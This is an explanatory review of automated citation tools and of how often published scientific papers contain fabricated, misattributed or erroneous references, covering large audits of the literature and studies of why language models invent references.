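# Automated citation tools in scientific writing: testing them for fabricated and misattributed references

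## What can go wrong with a citation?

Automated citation tools suggest papers for a scientist to cite, write a manuscript's reference list, or check that list for mistakes. Some only search catalogues of published work. Others run on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and can produce a convincing reference to a paper that doesn't exist. *GhostCite* (2026), an analysis of citation validity, acknowledges that scientists were getting references wrong well before language models. An imperfect tool is therefore still useful if it leaves a paper's citations better than the scientist would have made them alone.

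An author who relies on a result without proving it again cites the work that established it, so that readers can check it. The citation also credits the people who did the work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Are Citations Wrong?* that some researchers and organisations manipulate citation counts because evaluators use them to measure scientific influence.

Some citations are not evidence in the strict sense. In *ReCite*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 82,881 citations from computer science papers into eight categories by purpose, including background, comparison with another method, and criticism. A source needs to support less when it is cited only as background reading than when it is cited for a measurement.

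A reference is the entry in the paper's list that describes a cited work, and a citation is the link the author makes between a particular sentence and that entry. A dozen citations can point to the same reference, and some of them can be wrong even when every detail in the reference is right. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a citation as a pair consisting of the citing sentence and the passage in the cited paper that should justify it.

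### The parts of a reference

For example, a paper might state, "A Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English-to-German translation test, more than 2 points above the best earlier results." The Transformer is a neural network design that most current language models use, and BLEU measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) is the right source because it introduced the design and reported the result.

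A reference to that paper gives its eight authors, title, year, conference proceedings and page numbers, 5998 to 6008. Other details vary. *Learning Accurate Integer Transformer Machine-Translation Models* (2020) includes the dates and place of the conference, while *Mask Attention Networks* (2021) leaves those out and adds seven editors and a publisher. Both references identify the paper correctly, although the 2021 one has a stray space in the middle of one author's first name. A reference to a journal article gives the journal's name and a volume number instead of the proceedings.

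Many references also carry an identifier, a code that points to one publication. The most common is the DOI (digital object identifier), which works as a permanent web link. Biomedical references often also have a PubMed number, which points to a record in the PubMed database. A DOI is useful for checking a reference because, as Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) observe in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, it either leads to the right paper or does not. But while all the highly cited medical papers in their sample had a DOI, only 70% of the highly cited papers in artificial intelligence did. The conference version of *Attention Is All You Need*, for example, has no DOI.

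### The databases

Checking a reference means comparing it with a record somewhere, and five databases come up repeatedly.

Crossref registers DOIs for about 24,000 member organisations, including publishers, universities and funders, which supply their own records. Crossref (2026) counted 182.5 million records in April 2026. According to Crossref's *On metadata enrichment*, 67% of the works are journal articles, and the records have gaps and errors. A genuine DOI can be missing from Crossref because eight other agencies register DOIs in separate systems.

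PubMed, a free database run by the US National Library of Medicine, covers biomedicine and the life sciences, so a genuine paper on machine translation will usually not be there. It holds abstracts and bibliographic details but not full text. According to the laboratory encyclopedia LIMSWiki, it had more than 40 million records in March 2025.

OpenAlex, a non-profit catalogue, is much broader. It gathers records from Crossref, the DOI agency DataCite, and institutional and national repositories, according to its page *How it's built*. By January 2026 it held 477 million works (OpenAlex, 2026). That figure is not directly comparable with Crossref's or PubMed's because an update in November 2025 added datasets, software and other research objects, as the university librarian Aaron Tay notes. OpenAlex also tries to merge copies of the same work. According to its *Works Overview*, it treats a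 shared identifier as proof of a match and uses software to compare titles and author names when there is none.

Semantic Scholar is a free search engine from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Its *Librarian Resources* page lists more than 200 million papers across the sciences, social sciences and humanities. Google Scholar covers a very wide range of material from across the web. An older comparison by OpenAlex lists it at 389 million works and describes its data as closed. A checking program can download the whole of Crossref or OpenAlex, but not Google Scholar.

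None of these is an error-free standard. In December, Srivatsa (2025, *Older works referencing newer works*) asked on OpenAlex's user forum how a paper from 2020 could cite one from 2025. The cited paper was the very well-known *Attention Is All You Need*. Other users traced the wrong date to a Chinese preprint server (a site for papers that have not yet gone through a journal), which had registered eight DOIs for copies of the paper, all leading to dead pages. OpenAlex had attached one of these DOIs to its record of the paper and used that DOI's date. The 2020 paper had cited the original correctly, without a DOI. A program that relied on the OpenAlex record would have raised a false alarm by flagging the correct year, 2017, as a mistake.

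### The tools

With a reference manager such as Zotero, the author decides what to cite, and the software stores the references the author has collected and formats them in the style a journal requires. It usually imports the details from a database or a publisher's page, along with any mistakes there.

Citation recommenders make part of that decision. The author supplies a passage or a manuscript, and the program proposes existing papers, traditionally the ones whose text most resembles the passage. Huang and colleagues argue that resemblance is the wrong criterion, because a paper can be on the same topic as a sentence without supporting the sentence's claim. Their program, ReCite, looks up candidates in Semantic Scholar and compares details such as the title and abstract with the sentence before it accepts one. If none fits, it rewrites the query and searches again.

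A chatbot runs on a language model, which learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and writes by repeating that prediction, one word or fragment of a word at a time. When someone asks a chatbot for references and it has no access to a search engine, it generates them from memory, without consulting a catalogue of real papers. *GhostCite* explains that the form of references is easy to imitate because they follow a rigid template.

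Most current chatbots can also search. In this process, called retrieval, the software fetches web pages or database records before or while the model writes, and adds them to the text the model works from. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, tested three such chatbots on medical questions: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT with GPT-5.5. They did not test the "deep research" modes that some companies offer. These research agents search in many steps, using what they find to decide on the next search, then write a long report with citations.

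Reference checkers run after the reference list has been written. *CiteCheck* (2026) searches scholarly databases for publications that might match each reference, scores the match, and classifies the reference as an exact match, a real work with minor errors in its details, or a fabrication. It does not check whether the cited work supports the sentence that cites it.

These categories overlap in practice. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, built a system in which a chatbot does the job of a reference manager. The author writes something as loose as "Devlin paper from 2018" in a draft, and the language model works out which paper the author means and searches DBLP, a computer science bibliography. The system then copies the record from DBLP straight into a file, so the model never retypes it.

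### Four ways to get one sentence wrong

The sentence about the Transformer's translation score can go wrong in four ways, and each calls for a different test.

**Fabricated reference.** The cited work does not exist. An invented example is "Vaswani, A. and Shazeer, N. (2018). Attention models for German translation. *Journal of Neural Translation*, 4, 112–127". Both authors are real and have worked on this subject, so a reader who knows the field could easily miss the error. A checker can look up the reference in a database. If the title and authors appear together, the work almost certainly exists. A failed search is less conclusive because the database may not cover the work, so a careful checker tries several. A working DOI is not enough to confirm the reference, since it may lead to a different paper.

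**Metadata error.** The work exists, but the reference gets a detail wrong, such as dating *Attention Is All You Need* to 2018 or omitting one of its eight authors. Szeider found that a language model with web search sometimes "corrected" unfamiliar names to more common ones, changing the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad. To catch such errors, a checker has to compare each field of the reference with a reliable record, as Rao and Callison-Burch did for nine fields.

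That comparison has to allow for legitimate differences. Of the 997 papers that Rao and Callison-Burch first sampled, 134 existed both as a preprint and in a journal or proceedings, and in quantum computing the share was 44.8%. A correct reference to the preprint may have a different year and no page numbers. Even a single version can have two defensible dates. OpenAlex's *Why is the date field wrong and how can I fix it* mentions a work that came out in 2016 in a volume dated 2017.

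Studies also differ on how many details can be wrong before a reference no longer describes a real work. In their medical study, Liu and colleagues used a sensible rule: they counted a flawed reference as real if the remaining information clearly pointed to one study. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set for reference checkers, includes 1,000 references in which a plausible false title replaces the real one while the other details stay the same, and classes them all as hallucinated. Under the medical study's rule, some of these would be metadata errors, because the authors, year and pages still lead to one paper. Two studies could therefore report different fabrication rates for the same list.

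**Misattribution** occurs when the work exists and the reference is accurate, but the work does not support the sentence that cites it. Suppose a sentence about the Transformer's translation scores cites *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the vision transformer. A similarity search could well propose this paper because it describes the Transformer design, but its experiments are on image recognition and it reports no translation scores. A database lookup would find the paper and a field-by-field comparison would find no errors, so a person or program has to read the source to detect the problem.

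Huang and colleagues use the same two papers to explain misattribution, but with a looser claim about the Transformer's success in language processing generally. This case is less clear-cut, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues write in their introduction that Transformers have become the model of choice in language processing, citing Vaswani and colleagues. Their vision paper would therefore give the claim some support, though secondhand, so a small change in a sentence's wording can change the way the same citation fails.

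An author can also cite the right paper for a claim it does not fully support. In their study of misrepresented sources, Liu and colleagues distinguish nine types of error, several of which could easily occur here. Giving the score as 38.4 would be a numeric error. Saying that the Transformer beat earlier systems on every language task would be an over-generalisation, since Vaswani and colleagues tested it on two translation tasks and on parsing English sentences. If the sentence added that the system ran well on mobile phones, the paper would support only part of it. To catch these errors, the reader has to look beyond the abstract, find the relevant passage and compare it with the whole sentence. This takes longer than looking up a title, and many studies of citation tools do not attempt it. The medical study by Liu and colleagues, for instance, names misattribution as a distinct problem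 but reports only metadata errors and references that match no real publication.

**Poor choice of source.** The work exists, the reference is accurate and the source supports the sentence, but the author should have cited something else. The source may be second-hand. For example, a later survey article might repeat the 28.4 figure and credit it to Vaswani and colleagues. Citing the survey credits the wrong people and makes readers go through it to find the original paper, and if the survey miscopied the number, the mistake spreads. The source may also be out of date. *Attention Is All You Need* is the right reference for the Transformer's score in 2017, but not for the best score today. Or the journal may have withdrawn (retracted) the paper because of serious error or misconduct.

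Databases can help identify citations of retracted papers. Crossref adds data from Retraction Watch's list of retracted papers to its own records, but the coverage is incomplete. A thread active in November 2026 on the Crossref community forum concerned a retraction that was on Retraction Watch's list but missing from Crossref's metadata. Even with a complete list, a citation of a retracted paper would not necessarily be an error, since an author may cite the paper to discuss its retraction.

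Experts have to judge the remaining problems. To test whether chatbots chose good sources, the medical study used a standard that experts had already set, the systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Cochrane's reviewers list the studies they included and those they excluded, with reasons such as the study's design, its patients or the treatment it used for comparison. Those reasons depend on the review's question, so a trial excluded from a narrow review could still be relevant to the broader question that a patient or doctor had asked the chatbot.

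## How many published references are wrong or invented?

To judge a citation tool, we need some idea of how often scientists get citations wrong without one. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have compared published citations with their sources since 1985. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 of these studies, covering about 32,000 citations, and estimated that 16.9% of citations contain an error. References to works that do not exist used to be rare. They have become more common since 2024, though two large audits from May 2026 give very different counts.

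### Misattribution in medical papers

Baethge and Jergas call these mistakes quotation errors, and most are misattributions. The term excludes errors in the reference itself, such as a misspelt name.

In a major error, the source does not support the claim at all. In the 1985 study, De Lacey and colleagues gave the example of firm statements about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, that cited sources which never mentioned the condition. A minor error gets a detail wrong without undermining the claim. One paper referred to 42 patients when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 8.0% of citations contain a major error and 7.8% a minor one. Their total of 16.9% also includes second-hand citations, which are a poor choice of source rather than a misattribution. These made up 5.3% of citations in the 18 studies that recorded them.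 The three figures do not add up to the total because they come from different sets of studies.

Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had published a much higher estimate in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), with a total error rate of 25.4% and a major error rate of 11.9% across 28 studies. The estimates differ because of the denominator, not because authors became more careful. A paper cites the average reference about 1.56 times, but many of the older studies divided the number of errors by the number of references. Twenty errors among 100 references give a rate of 20%, but a paper would cite those references about 156 times, so the rate per citation is 13%. For the 2025 paper, Baethge and Jergas made this correction wherever a study had not reported the number of citations. When they applied it to the original 28 studies, the total error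 rate fell to 17.0%. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, had already recalculated the older data per citation and found a rate of 14.5% for original research articles.

These figures are all imprecise. A new study of the same kind could plausibly find a total between 5% and 46%, according to the prediction interval in the 2025 paper. Some of that spread comes from differences between raters. Raters usually agreed well on whether a citation was wrong, but in the one study Jergas and Baethge found with separate figures for minor errors, they agreed poorly on those. The 8% for major errors is therefore the safer standard for a tool.

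Error rates showed no trend across citations published from 1984 to 2022. Baethge and Jergas think their estimate may be among the last to be largely unaffected by AI, so it is a reasonable record of the errors authors make on their own. It covers only medicine, and the underlying studies rarely looked at review articles or editorials.

A letter about opioids shows how widely one reference can be misattributed. In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, who had examined hospital records and concluded that patients given narcotics rarely became addicted. Their data did not cover people taking the drugs at home. By the end of March 2017, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, other authors had cited the letter 608 times. Researchers writing in the same journal found that 72% of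 those citations used the letter as evidence that opioid treatment rarely led to addiction, and 81% did not mention that the patients were in hospital. Citations more than doubled in 1996, the year the opioid OxyContin came on the market.

### Copied references

Errors like these spread more easily if authors copy citations from each other's reference lists. In the early 2000s, two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, devised a way to use misprints to estimate how common this copying is. Two authors are unlikely to mistype a page number the same way by chance, so a repeated misprint suggests that one copied it from the other, or that both copied it from a third author.

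In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used repeated misprints to estimate how many citing authors had gone to the original paper. They studied citations to a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had about 4,300. They found 196 misprints in the volume, page or year, but only 45 different ones, the most common of which appeared 78 times. At least 151 of the 196 misprints (196 − 45) must therefore have been copied. If the authors responsible for the other 45 all went to the original, the share of citing authors who did so is about 45/196, or 23%.

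This is generous, since some of the people who made a new misprint were probably copying too. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore built a simple model. Each new author finds the paper in someone else's reference list. With probability R the author takes the details from the original, and with probability 1 − R copies them from the list. In either case the author makes a new misprint with probability M. After N citations the expected number of distinct misprints is NM, and the total settles at NM/(R + M − RM). Eliminating M gives

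R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D)

For the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper, this figure is 22%, or 17% after correcting for the finite number of citations. In a fuller study, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury fitted the model to twelve famous physics papers and concluded that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other reference lists.

Critics objected that some misprints are easier to make than others, but even a misprint with a one-in-fifty chance would appear only about four times among 196, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Some authors had repeated their own mistakes in later papers, and allowing for that raises the first estimate of R from 23% to 29%. The citation database had also introduced errors. Of the 88 supposed misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up in the original articles, 16 were correct. The copying estimate remains high after these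 adjustments.

Whether the authors had read the papers is much less certain. A scientist can read a paper and then copy its reference from somewhere convenient. Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that this is rare but have no direct evidence. They also count anyone who took the details from a trusted database as a "reader", though that doesn't require opening the paper. Their result describes how authors assemble reference lists, and it comes from very famous papers in one field.

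Software can now be the source of a citation error that many papers repeat. Sixteen of the conference papers analysed for *GhostCite* gave the same wrong title for AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust. The researchers traced the error to the citation button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions.

Authors also cited nonexistent works before chatbots could suggest any. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, investigated "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer and two co-authors, supposedly published in 2000. The publisher Elsevier had made it up to show authors how to format a reference. A search of the Web of Science, a citation database, returned 398 papers citing it. Nearly 90% were conference papers, most likely because authors had typed their manuscripts into a template and forgotten to delete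 the example. About 40 were in established journals. Harzing and Kroonenberg could open 12 of the 20 most cited papers, and in eight of them the reference was attached to a statement on an unrelated subject.

### The rise in references that match nothing

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical articles, and three preprint servers: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

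They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of references. They then used a language model to remove entries that were not academic works, re-extracted badly parsed titles, and repeated the search, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if the search returned a clear match or if several papers had cited a work with that title.

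The share of references without a match had been fairly steady until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the excess. They did not label individual references as fabricated, because some real publications fail any search of this kind.

| Collection | Papers in the audit | Estimated fabricated references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
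|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% of references | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the delay may reflect the later arrival of AI search and research assistants, which made it easier to produce citations automatically. Slow journal publication could explain a delay in PubMed Central, but is unlikely to explain one on arXiv, where papers appear soon after submission.

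These shares are small compared with the rate at which people miscite real papers. If 8% of citations in medicine are seriously wrong, a reader of PubMed Central is roughly thirty times as likely to find a citation to a real paper that does not support the sentence as a reference to a paper that does not exist. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts citations and the second counts references. But fabricated references add to the older problem of misattribution, and Zhao and colleagues did not check whether the real references in the same papers supported the sentences that cited them, so their audit cannot show whether language models have made misattribution more or less common.

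The fabricated references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the proportion of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the proportion with half or more unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. The increases on PubMed Central were 1.4 and 0.02 points. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence against a few bad actors being responsible. They suggest that authors accept batches of recommended references, some real and some fabricated, without checking them all. SSRN fits this explanation less well, because the proportion of papers with mostly unmatched references grew there by 2 points.

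Several patterns link the rise to language models. Zhao and colleagues estimated the use of AI in writing from the wording of arXiv abstracts. Subfields with more signs of AI writing had more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match), and so did individual papers with more of these signs. Rates were higher in computer science and the social sciences, where other researchers have reported heavy use of AI for writing. Affected papers tended to have a single author or a small team, and their authors had published less. On arXiv, their last authors had 62.1% fewer earlier papers than last authors in a comparison group. These patterns and the timing make language models the most likely main cause of the increase. However, the evidence is correlational, and inexperienced authors working alone might check their references less carefully with any tool.

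Moderators and journals remove only a minority of fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were fabricated, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected the manuscripts for other faults. An estimated 78.8% of fabricated references still appeared on the site.

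To test whether journals remove fabricated references, the team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central. Of the fabricated references, 85.3% remained in the published versions. The test covers only preprints that a journal published, so it doesn't count cases where editors rejected a manuscript because of its references. Fabrication rates were markedly higher in the least influential tenth of journals and markedly lower in the most influential tenth. Among the rest, rates ranged from 0.11% to 0.24%, with no clear pattern.

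### References with the wrong identifier

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for individual fabricated references. They started with 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, covering January 2023 to mid-February 2026. Of the 125.6 million references in these papers, they kept the 97.1 million (77%) that had a PubMed number.

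Their software looked up each number and compared the record with the details in the reference. When the two differed, automatic filters removed mismatches caused by parsing faults, and a language model screened out harmless differences such as a loosely abbreviated title. The software then searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Topaz and colleagues classified a reference as real but with the wrong identifier if the search found the work, and as fabricated if none of the four had it.

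A checking system found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 from January to mid-February 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 results and found a precision of 91%, meaning that about nine in ten references the system flagged as fabricated really were. Their check could not measure how many fabricated references the system had missed.

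As in the audit by Zhao and colleagues, most affected papers had few fabricated references, with 91% containing one or two. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, describes a much worse case, a 2025 paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references Topaz and colleagues checked were fabricated. All 18 suited the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. In another case, two authors published 11 papers in one surgical journal that together contained 15 fabricated references. The team considered this consistent with a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, against 10.6 for other types, which is a concern because readers often use reviews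 to find the original research.

### Why the two audits differ

In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Their collection averaged about 66,000 papers a month, so that is roughly 340 fabricated references a month. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025, about 24 times as many. The two sets of papers are similar in size once the 10% sample is scaled up, so most of the difference must come from the methods used.

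The largest difference is probably the Lancet audit's restriction to references with a PubMed number. A nonexistent work has no PubMed number, so a reference to it could enter the audit only if it carried the number of a different paper. A later article by Topaz's group, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), confirms that the flagged references had plausible but nonexistent titles and authors, with identifiers that led to unrelated papers. A fabricated reference with no identifier, or with only a DOI that leads nowhere, would have been among the 28.5 million references that the team set aside.

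Topaz and colleagues describe the references without a PubMed number as mostly websites, books and reports. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argued that the most blatant fakes are probably among them, but didn't estimate how many there are. The reader pointed out that few journals ask authors for PubMed numbers, so the publisher's or archive's software probably added most of them by matching each reference to the closest record. The reader's example was a materials science article with nine apparently fabricated references whose DOIs lead nowhere. That article is outside PubMed Central, so it doesn't show how common such references are in the archive. But the argument is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 8,140 fabricated references for August 2025. If all of those lacked a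 PubMed number, they would make up only about 1% of the references without one.

If the reader is right, the Lancet audit caught mainly the fabricated references that software had matched to the wrong paper. Its total would then be far too low, but its trend could still be accurate. If the software mismatches about the same share of fabricated references each year, a twelvefold rise in mismatched ones means a twelvefold rise overall.

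The standard of proof also differs. Topaz and colleagues applied several filters to avoid false accusations, and counted a reference as fabricated only if they could not find the work in any of four databases. Zhao and colleagues count everything above the old baseline, which would include fabricated references but also any that have become harder to match for other reasons since 2022. For example, the excess would grow if authors now cite more material that the databases cover poorly, or if databases are slow to add the newest papers. Zhao and colleagues report that their estimates held up well when they varied the method, so such changes are unlikely to account for a gap of this size. Still, their PubMed Central figure of 8,140 is less certain than its precision suggests.

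Both audits look for titles that match no publication, so neither counts a real title with made-up authors as a fabrication. Neither team read the cited works to check for misattribution. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the Lancet audit had picked "low-hanging fruit". In his view, AI-generated citations that exist but are inaccurate, biased or incomplete are the bigger problem, and nobody can yet detect them reliably.

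The Lancet count is a firm minimum for biomedicine, but the estimate by Zhao and colleagues is probably closer to the true figure.

### What caused the error in a particular paper

Neither audit can establish that a language model produced the fabricated reference in a given paper. Zhao and colleagues found only an excess of unmatched references across thousands of papers, and some of those in any one paper will be ordinary errors. Topaz and colleagues can identify a particular fabricated reference but can't determine its origin, a limit that *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a review of checking tools, also emphasises. Topaz and colleagues list paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible sources. According to CIDRAP, they also say that changes in which journals the archive includes may have contributed to the rise.

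Signs of AI writing in a paper are also weak evidence of where a bad reference came from, because nearly every recent paper has them. An analysis cited in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* estimated that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed such signs. The same figure suggests that most authors who use AI programs publish papers without any fabricated reference that the Lancet audit could detect. Many of them will have used a chatbot only to polish their sentences.

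Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of the papers with one or two fabricated references probably contain honest mistakes by authors who did not check what an AI tool had given them. This is plausible given how thinly the fabricated references are spread, but it is his judgement, as the audit did not measure intent.

### Conference papers and newer counts

Computer science researchers took up language models early, so their conference papers are an obvious place to look for fabricated references. *GhostCite* checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, published from 2020 to 2025. The software flagged 2,530 citations whose titles it could not match. A team of 16 people spent about a month checking these by hand and confirmed that fewer than a third were invalid. The invalid citations appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of those checked.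 Most (603) were to works that could not be traced, and another 135 were to real works but had wrong details.

The yearly share of papers with at least one invalid citation stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. At the earlier average of 0.89%, more than half of the affected papers in 2025 would have been expected anyway. The 604 affected papers are therefore a mixture of ordinary mistakes and errors from whatever changed in 2025. Nearly nine in ten of them had only one invalid citation.

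Automated counts can be much higher. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites a check by Russinovich and colleagues in which roughly one in twenty papers from two 2025 conferences, NeurIPS (on AI) and USENIX Security, had at least two references that were probably fabricated. That is three times the 2025 rate in *GhostCite* for papers with even one invalid citation. The two checks covered different mixes of conferences and also differed in how much people reviewed the results. *Instrument Effects* notes that an automatic verifier can give a real but poorly indexed work the same score as one that does not exist. The one-in-twenty figure needs manual confirmation before anyone relies on it, because the *GhostCite* team rejected many automated flags when they checked them by hand.

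Zhao and colleagues cite two smaller counts that list individual cases. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, listed 100 fabricated references in papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe identified 300 affected papers at computational linguistics conferences.

Counts from the second half of 2026 show that the problem is continuing. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a September study of computing education research, started with 464 suspicious references. The researchers checked them conservatively by hand and confirmed 30 as fabricated, in 14 papers, all from the most recent part of their collection. At SIGCSE TS, one of the field's conferences, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. These numbers are small enough that a single paper can change them a lot. One paper at another conference, UKICER, contained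 seven fabricated references.

One of the 30 had the title and venue of a real paper but credited it entirely to prominent researchers in the field who had not written it. The audits by Zhao and Topaz would both have missed it, as would the title search used for *GhostCite*.

In the Netherlands, the share of scientific articles that cite nonexistent works has grown sevenfold since ChatGPT arrived, according to *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026), an August report from Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site. The affected fields range from psychology to cancer research. This increase is hard to compare with the twelvefold rise in the Lancet audit because such multiples depend heavily on how rare the references were at the start.

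### Invented works in the databases

Fabricated references are beginning to appear in the databases people use to check for them. Google Scholar lists some works that it has found only in other papers' citations. Zhao and colleagues found that some of their unmatched references had an entry of this kind but no real publication behind it. The rate of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. An author who searches for a suspicious title and sees it listed may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the paper exists.

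*Un estudio detectó autores "fantasmas" de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026), a report in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, describes a preliminary study that found 1,655 records crediting academic works to authors who appear to be fictitious.

Auditors, like individual authors, can mistake a fabricated reference for a real one if enough papers have cited it. Zhao and colleagues accept a reference as real when Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited the same title. Their count of fabricated references would therefore probably miss the Van der Geer article, which has hundreds of citations.

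## Why do language models invent references, and how often?

The audits of published papers can't show which program wrote a fabricated reference or how many correct ones it also wrote. Researchers can find out by asking language models for references and checking the results. Every model in the two largest tests invented some references, with the share ranging from about a tenth to nearly all.

### Writing a reference from memory

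A language model with no search engine writes a reference the same way it writes any other text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and adds one of the likelier ones. If someone asks for the source of the Transformer design, "Vaswani" is a very likely first word because that name appears next to that subject in a great many reference lists in the training text. Once "Vaswani, A." is in place, "Shazeer" becomes the most likely second author, and the model continues this way through the title to the page numbers. The reference comes out right even though the model looked nothing up.

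The training text contains much less information about a paper that few others have cited. The model may have learned which surnames are common in the field, how titles are usually worded and which journals publish such work, but no single continuation is clearly more likely than the others, and the procedure still produces one. Each part of the reference also affects the next, so an invented title tends to get a journal that suits it.

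In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, for example, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, which groups customers by their buying habits. One answer was "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others. That paper does not exist, but most parts of the reference are real. Researchers named Chitturi and Raghunathan wrote a marketing paper together in 2007, the title of a 2005 article by three other people begins with "RFM and CLV", and the journal in the reference exists.

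### Why often-cited papers come out right

If this account is correct, a model should more accurately cite papers that appear more often in its training text. Niimi tested this by asking GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checking all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with at least one wrong detail, and 17 matched no paper.

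Niimi then scored how closely each reference to a real paper matched the true record. The score rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, and the correlation was strong (0.75 across 81 papers). Citation counts are only a proxy for how often a reference appeared in the training text, which Niimi did not measure.

An extended version of the study, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025), puts the point where accurate recall begins to take over at about 90 citations. The lowest citation count among the near-perfect copies is 1,248, but a higher count doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the study's examples of errors include papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. In the last case, the model seems to have merged two famous papers by Goodfellow and colleagues, "Generative adversarial nets" and "Generative adversarial networks", and added a subtitle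 that neither has.

Language models need more repetition to learn some parts of a reference than others. GPT-4.1 began to get titles and first authors right for papers with fairly few citations, but co-authors and journal names only for papers with around 1,000. Niimi suggests this is because people often mention a paper's title and first author in ordinary text, while the other details rarely appear outside reference lists.

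The year showed almost no relationship with citation count. Niimi attributes this to the model producing a date typical of the topic. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, because it specified recent papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. All four faulty references that Niimi compares with the true record are dated 2023.

*GhostCite*, which tested 13 models as well as auditing conference papers, also found that models reproduce famous works most reliably. Across repeated requests, the titles that recurred most were well-known ones such as "U-Net" in computer vision. References with recent dates were the least reliable, with 98.75% of those dated 2025 matching no real title, compared with 27.61% of those dated 2000. Recent papers have had less time to collect citations, and papers published after a model's training cutoff can't be in its training text.

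### Looking inside a model

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, looked for the origin of these errors in a model's internal activity. They first had nine openly available models write about 108,000 references on computer science topics. Author lists were again the weakest part. When asked for 15 references at once, no model got the authors right more than 14% of the time. The best one, Qwen2.5-32B, got every field right in only 8.0% of references, rising to 10.5% when asked for five at once. The citation style made no measurable difference.

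The team then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect errors in a given field from Qwen2.5-32B's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they were trained on, but 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields, which is close to chance. The internal activity is therefore largely different when the author list is wrong than when the title is wrong. This fits Niimi's finding that a model can reproduce one part of a reference and invent the next.

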